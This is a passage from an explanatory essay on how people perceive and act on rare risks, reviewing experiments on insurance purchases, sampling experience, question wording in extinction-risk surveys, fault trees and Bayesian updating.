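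A threshold would produce this result, but Slovic and colleagues also considered that losing 1,000 points may feel less than 1,000 times as bad as losing 1 point. People who feel this way would prefer a small chance of the big loss to a certain payment of 1 point. The urn game cannot separate these explanations because it recorded only whether people bought insurance at a set price. The most they would pay could separate them, since people who find big losses less than proportionally bad would still pay something for cover, while people for whom the risk falls below the threshold would pay nothing.

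In *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior*, Kunreuther and Slovic (1977) report how people in these experiments, and homeowners in a related survey, explained their decisions. They tended not to worry about unlikely hazards, and they saw insurance as an investment, so a policy that never paid out seemed like a waste of money. Kunreuther and Slovic had some sympathy with the lack of worry, because people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and anyone who attended to every remote threat would get nothing else done. Firms can also have a threshold of probability below which they ignore a risk. Before the Bhopal disaster of 1984, according to Kunreuther and colleagues, chemical companies thought such an accident so unlikely that they ignored the possibility.

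Ignoring one remote risk usually does little harm, but a person who ignores them all can be badly exposed. Someone who faces 1,000 unrelated dangers, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, has about a 9.5% chance of suffering at least one of them in a given year.

A threshold could also come from the effort of finding out how large a risk is. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, imagine people who weigh costs and benefits correctly but must spend time or money to learn the true probability of a rare event. If the search seems likely to take more time or money than it is worth, they never start. This is sensible when little money is at stake. An afternoon of research is worthwhile for the owner of a $300,000 house with a 1 in 100 chance of being destroyed each year, but the owner learns this only by doing the research. An owner who guesses that the chance is 1 in 100,000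 will put the expected loss at $3 a year and see no reason to look further.

Some of the survey evidence fits this account. Many of the 3,061 homeowners interviewed in areas prone to floods or earthquakes had little idea how likely a disaster was or how much damage it might do. A large number of the uninsured expected no federal aid, so they weren't counting on a government rescue. But the effort of searching for information cannot fully explain homeowners' decisions. Kunreuther and Slovic found that even those with definite figures in mind often made decisions that the figures did not justify.

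### Bids for insurance that split in two

McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) let people bid real money for insurance against a loss of $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%. At that probability the expected loss was 4 cents, but some people bid nothing and others bid much more.

The split remained when the researchers raised the loss to $40, so it probably didn't arise just because four cents is hardly worth thinking about. It also persisted through 50 rounds, but people could not have learned much about the risk from the repetition, because a 1% event has a 61% chance of never happening in 50 rounds. Bids of exactly zero are better evidence for a threshold than the urn game, although someone who valued the cover at a few cents might also not have bothered to bid.

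When some people ignore a small risk and others exaggerate it, the average may not describe any of them. Suppose half of a group bids nothing for insurance against a 1% chance of losing $40, and the other half bids 80 cents. The average bid is 40 cents, which is exactly the expected loss, so a researcher who saw only the average would conclude that the group judged the risk perfectly.

*Valuing Insurance Against Small Probability Risks* (Mankai, Marchand and Le, 2024), the largest summary of such studies, combined 38 studies of what people say they would pay, or bid, to insure property against unlikely losses. The average was 87% of the expected loss. That could mean everyone would pay slightly less than the expected loss, or that half would pay nothing and half would pay 1.74 times the expected loss. The analysis used the average from each study, so it cannot distinguish between these possibilities.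 The difference matters because a small discount would win over buyers who value the cover at 87% of the expected loss, but not people who treat the chance of loss as zero. One study the paper cites, an online experiment by Robinson and Botzen, points toward a split, because the Dutch homeowners who were inclined to buy flood insurance would pay well above the expected loss.

The split also appears when much more money is at stake. In the experiment by Schade and colleagues, many people would pay nothing for insurance, whether the stated probability was exact or vague, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was vague, fewer people would pay nothing and the rest would pay more. A vague probability might be high, which could push some people over their threshold.

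### When people insure more against rarer losses

The result of the urn game has not held up well in two later studies, which Theil (2000) reviews in *To Insure or not to Insure?*. Hershey and Schoemaker (1980) described similar risks in money instead of points, and participants preferred to insure against the rare large losses. Loubergé and Outreville (1994) suspected that the order of the questions mattered. When they mixed up the risks and asked about each separately, people again favoured insurance against the rare losses. When they grouped the questions in order of probability, as in the urn game, between 40% and 60% of people insured against each risk, with no clear preference.

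Theil then gave 118 students in Vienna a grouped questionnaire with the same six probabilities. He stated losses in money and probabilities as the number of losses per thousand, a format common in insurance. The result was the reverse of the 1977 finding:

| Chance of loss | Loss in the 1977 urn game (points) | Loss in Theil's questionnaire (money) | Theil's students who preferred insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
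| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 59.8% |
| 1 in 200 | 200 | 20,000 | 59.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 57.3% |
| 1 in 20 | 20 | 2,000 | 41.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 1 in 4 | 4 | 400 | 28.2% |

These figures are for insurance priced at the expected loss. The pattern was practically the same when Theil set the price higher or lower.

Theil pooled his results with those of Slovic's group and Loubergé and Outreville, more than 2,900 decisions, and concluded that the 1977 preference for insuring against small, likely losses was an artefact of the way the game presented losses and probabilities. The pooled data can't establish this, because only the 1977 participants had losses in points and only Theil's students had probabilities per thousand, so any effect of the format could equally be a difference between the groups. His own experiment does show that the preference is not a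 general rule.

Theil's students had nothing to lose, but participants in an experiment by Laury, McInnes and Swarthout (2009) could lose money they had earned. They first took a quiz on current events, American history and geography, which paid $60 for eight or more correct answers and $30 for fewer. All but one person earned the $60. Participants then considered 18 gambles, one at a time and in varying orders. Each gamble had a basket of white and orange balls, a loss for drawing an orange ball and a price for insuring against that loss. At the end, the researchers picked one gamble at random, filled a bucket with its mix of balls and drew one. If the ball was orange, anyone who had not bought insurance for that gamble lost the specified amount from their quiz money.

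Laury and her colleagues found that people bought more insurance against rarer losses than against more common ones when the expected loss and the price of insurance were the same. For example, a 1% chance of losing $60 and a 10% chance of losing $6 both have an expected loss of $0.60.

Earlier experiments had not isolated the effect of a loss's rarity. The urn game held the expected loss constant, but the points were imaginary, so people had little reason to fear even the largest loss, 1,000 points. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey used real money but kept the loss at $4, so the expected loss fell from $3.60 to 4 cents as the probability fell from 90% to 1%. People who bid nothing at 1% may have been reacting to the small expected loss rather than to its rarity.

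Imaginary stakes don't fully explain the 1977 result. Kunreuther and Slovic describe a five-hour computer game in which players ran a farm, chose crops and fertilizers, and bought insurance against natural hazards. Their earnings in the game determined their pay, and they too preferred to insure against likely small losses. But players made many decisions at once, and good years may have made up for bad ones, which would make insurance less valuable.

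Laury and her colleagues concluded that if people underinsure against real catastrophes, low probability cannot be the only cause. Their participants were told the exact odds, so they did not have to do the searching that Kunreuther and Pauly describe. Mankai and colleagues found that people would pay more, on average, in studies that told them the probability of loss. People might therefore ignore a flood risk they have never looked up, yet readily buy insurance once someone tells them the odds and the price together.

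Some people may still ignore risks below a certain probability. About 40% of Theil's students declined fairly priced insurance against a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100,000. Purchase rates can rise as losses get rarer even if a large minority ignores the rarest ones.

### Probabilities learned from experience

In the insurance experiments people read the odds, but in everyday life they often have only their own experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. A worried parent reads this figure on a website. The doctor knows it too, but may also have vaccinated children for years without seeing a case, so the two may disagree about whether the risk matters.

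Hertwig and colleagues tested this difference with 100 students in Israel. Half read a description of two options. The other half saw two buttons and could click them as often as they liked to see what each paid, before making one choice for real money. In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was chosen by 36% of those who read the description and 72% of those who sampled the buttons. Sampling also reduced the influence of rare prizes. When the options were a 2.5% chance of winning 32 points and a 25% chance of winning 3, 64% of the readers chose the rarer prize, compared with 12% of the samplers.

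Much of this difference came from what the samplers happened to see. They typically clicked 15 times, about seven per button, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. When the rare outcome was bad, those people chose the option containing it 92% of the time, compared with 50% for people who had seen it at least as often as expected.

With a rarer event the effect of small samples is stronger. If a loss has a 1% chance of happening on each draw, the chance of seeing none in 20 draws is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 82%. Suppose many people each make 20 draws and take what they see at face value:

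| Losses seen in 20 draws | Share of people | Apparent chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 0% |
| One | 16.5% | 5% |
| Two or more | 1.7% | 10% or more |

Suppose many people each estimate a 1% risk from their own 20 draws. Their estimates will average 1%, but no individual can arrive at 1%, because a single loss in 20 draws is already 5%. If the loss is $40, most people will see no losses and no reason to pay for insurance, while nearly all the rest will see one loss and think insurance is worth $2, five times its true value. So a group can split between ignoring a risk and exaggerating it even if nobody applies a threshold or distorted decision weights. The mistake is to trust such a small sample, since even a 14% chance of loss would produce 20 draws without one about 5% of the time.

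Sampling cannot explain the split bids in McClelland's experiment, because those bidders knew the odds. It may matter more for floods and earthquakes, because even 20 years in one house is a short time in which to observe a rare event.

### Estimates and choices that seem to disagree

People may choose as if a rare loss hardly matters without thinking it improbable. In *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, Barron and Yechiam (2009) had 24 students choose 100 times between two buttons. One always deducted 3 points. The other deducted 20 points with a probability of 15% and otherwise nothing, so both had an expected loss of 3 points. A 15% chance counts as rare only in this kind of laboratory work. After each choice, the students saw the outcomes of both buttons.

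In the last 50 rounds, the students also estimated the chance that the 20-point loss would come up next. Their estimates averaged 27%, although the loss had come up in only about 16% of rounds so far. At 27%, the risky button would have an expected loss of 5.4 points, compared with 3 for the other button. Yet they chose the risky button 80% of the time. Fifteen of the 24 students both overestimated the chance of the loss and favoured the button that carried it.

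Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, found the same averages but questioned whether anyone was being inconsistent. They looked at individual students round by round. In their two larger experiments, only 23% of students gave estimates unrelated to how long ago the last loss had occurred. The others seemed to be looking for a pattern in a random sequence, typically giving low estimates soon after a loss and higher ones as time passed. And 83% were less likely to choose the risky button when they thought a loss was more likely.

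This can produce the paradox. Suppose a student thinks a loss is due every fifth round, and estimates its chance at 10% in four rounds and 90% in the fifth. At 10% the risky button has an expected loss of 2 points, so she picks it, and at 90% it has an expected loss of 18 points, so she avoids it. Her estimates average 26% and she picks the risky button 80% of the time, much as Barron and Yechiam's students did. But each choice agrees with her estimate at that moment, so her mistake is in how she thinks the machine works.

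The students' memories support this reading. When Szollosi and colleagues asked at the end how many losses had occurred, the answers averaged about 15, compared with a true number of 18. Students who had overestimated the chance of a loss in each round did not overestimate the total.

*The impact of descriptions and incentives on the simultaneous underweighting and overestimation* (Liang, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2017), an earlier report that shares some of the same data, found that telling people the odds barely changed their estimates. Students' estimates averaged 28% when the actual chance, 15%, was displayed on the screen throughout, and 30% when it wasn't. The students could presumably read the number, so they may have taken a question about the next round as a request for a prediction. Paying for accuracy helped much more. The average estimate was 33% among students whose pay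 depended only on their choices, and 16% among those who made no choices and were paid only for accurate estimates.

Part of the paradox remains. In the round immediately after a loss, the students in Liang and colleagues' study put the chance of another loss at 20% on average, instead of the usual 30%. This should have made them more willing to choose the risky button, but those who couldn't see the odds chose it 60% of the time, down from 72% in other rounds. Barron and Yechiam had found the same pattern. When the odds were shown, students' choices hardly changed after a loss.

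Barron and Yechiam had also looked for this pattern outside the laboratory. In the summer of 2002 they questioned 85 Israeli students about a period of 700 days in which suicide bombings had taken place on 71. One group rated how cautious they were on different days, and another rated the chance of an attack. Both used a scale from 1, much less than usual, to 5, much more than usual:

| Average rating | Day after no attack | Day after a fatal attack |
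|---|---|---|
| Own caution | 2.58 | 3.56 |
| Chance of an attack | 3.52 | 2.21 |

The students' caution fitted the record of attacks better than their estimates did, because attacks were almost twice as common on the day after an attack as on other days. With so few attacks, though, this could be chance. Szollosi and colleagues' explanation does not easily account for the survey results, because people who acted on a belief that another attack was unlikely would have relaxed. Fear, advice from family or the sight of more police could explain the extra caution, and more police might also be a reason to think another attack less likely. Different students answered the two sets of questions, so the survey cannot show that any one student was more cautious on a day when they thought an attack less likely.

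## How the wording of a question changes the estimate

Rewording a probability that people read usually has a modest effect on what they do about it, but rewording a question that asks them to estimate a probability can change their answer enormously. In one group of college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When researchers asked again in a different way, it was 1 in 15 million.

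### A flood risk over one year and over thirty

A homeowner who hears that floods have a 1% chance of happening each year may put them below the threshold of concern. Over a 30-year mortgage, the same risk comes to about 26%. This is a cumulative probability, the chance that an event happens at least once over a longer period. If the chance in one year is p, and one year's outcome does not affect the next, the chance over n years is

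1 − (1 − p)^n

If a flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of 30 years in a row without one is 0.99^30, or about 74%. That leaves a 26% chance of at least one flood. Multiplying 1% by 30 gives 30%, which is a little too high because it counts the cases with several floods more than once. Over 200 years, multiplying gives an impossible 200%, while the first method gives 87%.

The formula also works only if the yearly chance is known. The resident near the chemical plant was unsure which of two accident rates was right, and the estimate of 1 in 917 was only their average. Putting that average into the formula gives a 20% chance of an accident over 200 years. Calculating the cumulative probability for each rate and then averaging, which is the correct method, gives only 10%. The shortcut's answer is too high because many of the expected accidents would be second or third accidents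 at a dangerous plant.

*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) tested whether people act differently when they see the cumulative probability. It reports six online experiments with about 9,400 participants. In the first, people had $95 and chose in each of 15 rounds between losing 45 cents for certain and taking a 1% chance of losing $45. Half read that the gamble had a 1% chance of a loss per play, and half read that it had a 26% chance of at least one loss in 30 plays. The later experiments presented the choice as flood insurance, with amounts in an invented currency. Each participant had a 1 in 100 chance of playing for real money.

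In the five experiments that compared the two figures, more people took the certain loss in the first round if they had seen the 30-year figure:

| Experiment | Saw 1% for one year or play | Saw 26% for 30 years or plays |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract gamble | 58% | 70% |
| Flood insurance | 62% | 77% |
| Flood insurance, with losses carried over between rounds | 56% | 68% |
| Flood insurance, residents of flood-prone counties | 72% | 78% |
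| Flood insurance, several periods compared | 56% | 73% |

After each round, people learned whether the loss had occurred, even if they had not taken the gamble. The gap between the groups stayed about the same over the 15 rounds, although earlier research suggested that people would come to rely on this experience and stop paying attention to the description. Charging a premium of almost three times the expected loss cut purchases by about 10 percentage points in both groups, so the gap remained.

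The one exception was among residents of flood-prone counties, 37% of whom had lived through a real flood disaster. In the round after a simulated flood, those who had seen the 30-year figure were no longer more likely to have insurance. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that people who had insurance tended to drop it after the flood, while those without it tended to buy it. More of the people who had seen the 30-year figure had insurance, so more of them could drop it.

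In the first two experiments, participants started each round with a new $95, and any real payment depended on one round picked at random, so the only chance that affected their own money was 1%. People who read 26% were reacting to a risk over a longer period than the one they faced. Their choices were not necessarily worse, though, because the certain loss equaled the gamble's expected loss. Anyone even slightly averse to risk should have accepted the certain loss whichever figure they saw. The 26% figure does apply to a homeowner who stays for 30 years.

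If the 30-year figure affects people only by misleading them about the yearly one, showing both should remove the effect. Residents of the flood-prone counties who saw both figures bought insurance 68% of the time over all the rounds, compared with 65% for those who saw only the yearly figure and 70% for those who saw only the 30-year figure. This comparison treats one person's 15 choices as if 15 people had made them, which makes small differences look more reliable than they are. In the first round, the group that saw both figures did not differ from any other group by a statistically significant amount.

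### Why a longer period did not help more

In the fifth experiment, the yearly chance was always 1%, but different groups saw it as 5% over 5 years, 10% over 10 years, 26% over 30 years or 87% over 200 years. Between 70% and 73% of each group bought insurance in the first round, so raising the stated chance from 5% to 87% made almost no difference.

The sixth experiment helps to explain why. In it, 2,303 people each made a single choice, and the probability varied separately from the period. As the stated probability rose from 1% to 87%, predicted purchases rose by about 34 percentage points when the period was 10 years, but by only 17 points when it was 200 years. In the fifth experiment, the effects of a higher probability and a longer period seem to have roughly cancelled out.

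Chaudhry and colleagues think people discount a probability spread over 200 years because they understand that the yearly risk must be lower. If so, people don't discount it nearly enough. A 26% chance works out to about 3% a year over 10 years but about 0.15% a year over 200 years, a 20-fold difference. Yet people bought insurance about as often for either period when the stated probability was below 50%, and the discount appeared mainly at higher probabilities. People may also have cared less about a period that extends far beyond their own lives.

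Some participants seem to have thought the danger would pass once the stated period ended. Among those who saw the 5-year or 10-year figure, purchases dipped just after the fifth or tenth round.

### Percentages and numbers of people

People can also respond differently to a probability when it is stated as a count of people. In 2000, Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient from hospital. 41% refused when they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, but only 21% refused when they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing one. Slovic argues that a count makes people picture the violent patients, while a percentage stays abstract. The two descriptions mean the same thing, and the respondents make such decisions professionally, though a 20% chance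 is much higher than the risks in most of this literature.

Price and Matthews (2009), in *From group diffusion to ratio bias*, confirmed an earlier finding that people think themselves less likely to be harmed as the number of people exposed to a threat rises, even when they are shown the probability. So a count may frighten people or reassure them, depending on whether it draws attention to the victims or to the size of the group.

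### Five per cent or 1 in 15 million

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the probability. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) to estimate probabilities themselves. Superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and experts put it at 6%. The organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, also surveyed 912 college graduates from the public. When these graduates gave percentages, their median estimates were close to those in the tournament.

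In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of events with known probabilities. One was the 1 in 2 chance that a fair coin lands tails. Others were the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and the 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. The survey then asked them to fill in a value for X so that there was a "1-in-X" chance of each catastrophe. The medians were as follows:

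| Event by 2100 | Estimate as a percentage | Estimate as 1 in X, after examples | Size of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 400 million lives, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530.

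The survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it cannot show which caused the drop. The format alone might have lowered the estimates, because people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, and expressing 1 in 15 million as a percentage means writing 0.0000067%. The examples alone might also have lowered them. Both medians were somewhat lower than the 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president, as one would expect if people looked for the least likely things on the list and decided that extinction was even less likely. Being asked a second time may also have had some influence.

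Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed a further test in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The researchers removed the least likely examples from the list, and several people then chose the lowest number left. Their answers seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything you have shown me", which is hard to turn into a probability.

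An older experiment shows that even one reference figure can change people's estimates. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people how many Americans died each year from various causes. They told some people that motor accidents killed 50,000 a year and others that electrocution killed 1,000. Those given the lower figure gave lower estimates. Both groups tended to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones.

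Three experiments in Persoskie and Downs (2015), *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, come closest to separating the effect of format from the effect of examples. People estimated the chance of unlikely hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" or "x in 100,000". The choice of scale strongly affected their estimates, and showing them the probabilities of other risks did not reduce this effect. It did tend to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, with less change for more common ones. Format and examples can each change an estimate, so either could have contributed to the 750,000-fold drop in the extinction survey, but these experiments don't show how much each contributed.

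They also don't show which answer about extinction is closer to the truth. The lower answer, 1 in 15 million, is hard to defend as a considered estimate. Toby Ord has put the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in a million. If that is roughly right, and most of it is a risk of extinction, 1 in 15 million is too low for all causes combined, even without counting pandemics, nuclear war or AI. The higher answer, 5%, is no better supported. It resembles the experts' number, but people who had good reasons for it probably wouldn't have abandoned it after reading about lightning.

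Many of them may have had no number in mind, only a feeling that extinction was unlikely. Karger thinks people who give a low number often do not know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He gave the example of an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and human extinction. When the interviewer asked if she meant there was no chance of it, she put the chance at around 15%, which someone else would find alarming.

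Examples can also raise an estimate, and sometimes improve it. During Karger's interview, Luisa Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings were probably more dangerous and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the true figure was around 1 in 50,000. This was one person answering one question, but it shows why researchers can't dismiss every such change as bias. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Morris, 2023) set out the institute's plans to test comparisons of this kind. A year later, Karger said early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers about rare events.

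### Splitting an event into its causes

Engineers sometimes analyse a possible failure with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts possible causes into branches. In *Fault trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start and asked how often each branch would be the cause. People largely failed to account for causes missing from the tree. When the researchers split one branch into two, people gave the two parts together more importance than they had given the whole.

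The participants included car mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience. When the tree combined everything other than the battery, the fuel system and the engine into one branch, that branch got 22% of the blame. When the researchers listed some of those causes separately, such as the starting and ignition systems, the same set of causes got 44%. The mechanics knew that cars have ignition systems, but they seem to have given such causes too little weight when the tree didn't name them.

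Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for this. People may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which causes belong under "all other", or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. They found that failing to think of causes was a broad problem, and that uncertainty about the categories could add to it.

Naming more causes cannot raise the total in a fault tree of this kind, because the branches always add up to 100%, but it can when people estimate each cause separately. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed this in 1994 by asking about the causes of death in the United States. On average, people estimated a 58% chance that a death was from natural causes. When people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average estimates added up to 73%.

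The same thing could greatly inflate an estimate of a rare catastrophe. Suppose someone never gives an answer below 1 in 1,000 for anything they consider possible. They would say 1 in 1,000 if asked about a catastrophe as a whole, but if asked about ten separate ways it could happen, they would say 1 in 1,000 for each, which adds up to about 1 in 100. Yet a list may remind people of dangers they had overlooked, and then the higher total could be the better estimate. To tell which has happened, someone has to check the estimates for the separate causes.

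Splitting an outcome into separate pathways can have the opposite effect when people are told the probability of each pathway instead of estimating it. Across seven main experiments, a team led by Karmarkar (2022) found that an outcome seemed less likely after people learned these probabilities, even though they also knew the total. The low probabilities of the individual pathways appeared to make the whole seem unlikely. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed these experiments and found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect. They suspected that these people had misunderstood the numbers. If so, the average effect is a poor guide to how most people respond to a list of pathways.

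### Whether experts are less affected

AI researchers also give different answers when a question is worded differently. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them. Some estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could lead to such an outcome.

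This looks like the fault-tree effect, in which people give a cause more weight once someone names it. But the difference is smaller than it looks from the medians, because people favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a slight shift in opinion can double a median. The averages were much closer, at about 19% and 16%. A third group answered the general question for the next 100 years only, and their median was 5%, the same as with no time limit. They may have expected nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the period, as many people did in the flood experiments.

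The wording had a larger effect on forecasts of when AI would overtake people. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. When the question was about machines being able to take over every occupation, the date was 2116. Both dates now look late, but the 69-year gap is hard to justify, since an occupation consists largely of tasks. Before the question about all occupations, people had considered several particular jobs, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give a later date.

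The wording of a question probably affects people less when they have settled views. Someone who has already worked out a 3% chance of catastrophe can write it as 1 in 33 without changing it, and superforecasters have more practice than most people at converting between formats. But AI experts may not have a settled view on the risk of extinction, and many of those in the survey may have been answering such a question for the first time. The mechanics and the forensic psychologists and psychiatrists were affected by how the question was presented, even though they were judging matters within their own field.

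The flood experiments give some support to the idea that experience helps. The 30-year figure raised purchases by about 6 percentage points among residents of flood-prone counties, compared with 12 to 17 points in the other experiments. More than half of these residents had bought flood insurance in real life and may already have made up their minds. But 72% of those who saw only the yearly figure bought insurance, which left less room for an increase.

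An obvious test would be to give AI experts and superforecasters the "1-in-X" question with the same examples. In an interview that Rodriguez and Harris published in September 2024, Karger said the institute had not yet done this. The experts' final median estimate in the tournament was a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100. If the new wording reduced that estimate by a factor of 600, a thousandth of the factor by which it reduced the public's, it would fall to 1 in 20,000.

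## Why people underreact to strong evidence and overreact to weak evidence

New evidence should change an estimate by the amount that Bayes' rule gives. To test whether people revise by that amount, psychologists need a task in which they know exactly how strong the evidence is. The usual task involves two urns, one with 70% red chips and 30% blue, the other with 70% blue and 30% red. The experimenter picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Suppose eight are red and four are blue. Participants then estimate how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red urn.

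A red chip is 2.33 times as probable from the mostly red urn as from the other, and each blue chip cancels out one red. That leaves four red chips, for a likelihood ratio of 2.33 to the fourth power, or about 30. Starting odds of 1 to 1 therefore become about 30 to 1, a probability of about 97%. Most people say 70% or 80%. The example comes from the psychologist Ward Edwards, who began this line of research in the 1960s with his student Larry Phillips. They and others found that people usually revised their estimates in the right direction but not far enough.

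Researchers usually describe this by raising the likelihood ratio to a power, b:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^b

If b is 1, the person follows Bayes' rule. If b is below 1, they underreact to the evidence, and if it is above 1, they overreact. Someone who answers 75% in the urn problem has moved to odds of 3 to 1 instead of 30 to 1, so their b is about a third.

A value of b that looks harmless in an urn problem can cause a large error when the event is rare. With b = 0.5, the 97% in the urn problem becomes 84%. Suppose someone puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 and then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100. With b = 1, the estimate rises to about 1 in 101. With b = 0.5, the evidence counts as a ratio of only 10, and the estimate rises to about 1 in 1,000. The person has multiplied their estimate by ten and may feel they have taken the evidence very seriously,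 but their figure for the expected loss is about a tenth of what it should be.

### How much people underreact

*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) pooled 16 papers that used this kind of task. When both urns were equally likely at the start, the best-fitting b was 0.20, or 0.38 in experiments that paid people for accuracy. People did much better after a single draw, with an average b of 0.70, or 0.86 with payment.

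People do worse with more draws because they pay too much attention to the proportion of each colour and too little to the number of draws. Kahneman and Tversky showed this in 1972 with two decks of cards. Two-thirds of the cards in one deck had one mark and a third had another, and in the second deck the proportions were reversed. Different groups saw samples of different sizes, always with twice as many of the first mark. The last column below is the b that would produce the median answer:

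| Cards drawn | Likelihood ratio | Correct answer | Median answer | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 4 | 80% | 68% | 0.54 |
| 8 and 4 | 16 | 94% | 70% | 0.31 |
| 40 and 20 | about 1 million | 99.9999% | 70% | 0.06 |

So b summarizes how far a person's answer fell short in a particular problem, rather than a fixed trait of that person.

People may also dislike giving answers close to 0% or 100%, but this cannot be the whole explanation. Griffin and Tversky (1992) gave people samples of 3 out of 3, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 9 and 10 out of 17, which all justify the same answer in their task. Yet the median answers became less extreme as the samples grew.

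A more basic objection is that evidence from urns differs from evidence in the real world. Winkler and Murphy argued in 1973 that pieces of real evidence often overlap, so people may have learned to discount them. Ten newspaper reports, for example, may all describe the same accident. Benjamin is not persuaded that this explains all the laboratory errors, since some of them also occur with coin flips, which everybody understands. But it is a good reason not to apply a b of 0.20 from urn experiments to real risks.

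### Where overreaction turns into underreaction

None of the 21 papers catalogued in Benjamin's appendix, which cover over 500 experimental conditions, used the standard two-urn task with draws weaker than a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A year without a disaster is far weaker evidence than that, so these experiments did not test how people respond to it.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) report an online experiment on 500 people. A computer picked a green or a purple deck with equal probability and drew one card, and people gave the chance that it came from each deck. The decks had different numbers of diamonds and spades, and people could see those numbers. When the decks were most alike, a card had a likelihood ratio of only 1.02. When they differed most, the ratio was about 20, and the experiment tested 14 strengths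 in between. More accurate answers gave people a better chance of a $100 bonus instead of a $10 one, though only five people were picked to receive any bonus.

People treated the weakest cards as if they were about twice as strong as they were. Overreaction turned into underreaction at a card that should move the estimate from 50% to 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. If S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, people on average acted as if it were 0.88 × S^0.76. This curve gives the following values:

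| Likelihood ratio of the card | Correct answer | Answer on the fitted curve | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 50.5% | 51.1% | 2.3 |
| 1.1 | 52.5% | 53.8% | 1.5 |
| 1.8 | 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 2.7 | 73% | 71% | 0.88 |
| 20 | 95% | 88% | 0.68 |

Augenblick and colleagues attribute this to imprecise perception. People have only a rough sense of how informative a card is, so their judgments lean toward the strength they expect evidence to have. This makes weak cards seem stronger than they are and strong cards seem weaker. If so, people with a less precise sense should make larger errors in both directions. Consistent with this, those who scored worse on a short reasoning test overreacted more to weak cards and underreacted more to strong ones. Both errors shrank with practice over twelve rounds. A dislike of answering "50%" doesn't explain the overreaction, because 69 of the 72 people who saw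 an uninformative card gave that answer.

The mistake also affected which information people bought. They could buy up to three cards before guessing, and most bought at least one that was too weak to be worth its price. When the cards were strong enough to justify buying all three, 81% bought fewer.

If the resident near the chemical plant followed this curve, their estimate would err in both directions. Starting from 1 in 917, it would rise to about 1 in 153 after an accident, when it should rise to 1 in 109. Each quiet year would count as nearly three, so after a century of yearly revisions the estimate would be about 1 in 5,700 instead of 1 in 2,040. If the resident instead revised only once, looking back over the whole century, the quiet years would be a single, stronger piece of evidence, and the curve would give about 1 in 1,860, a slight underreaction. How often people reconsider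 could therefore matter as much as how they weigh the evidence. These calculations also extrapolate the curve to evidence both weaker and stronger than any card in the experiment.

### Betting and stock options

Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in markets where people had more money at stake. They studied more than 5 million bets on over 20,000 games in five sports, and more than 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Prices in these markets imply a probability, such as the chance that a team will win.

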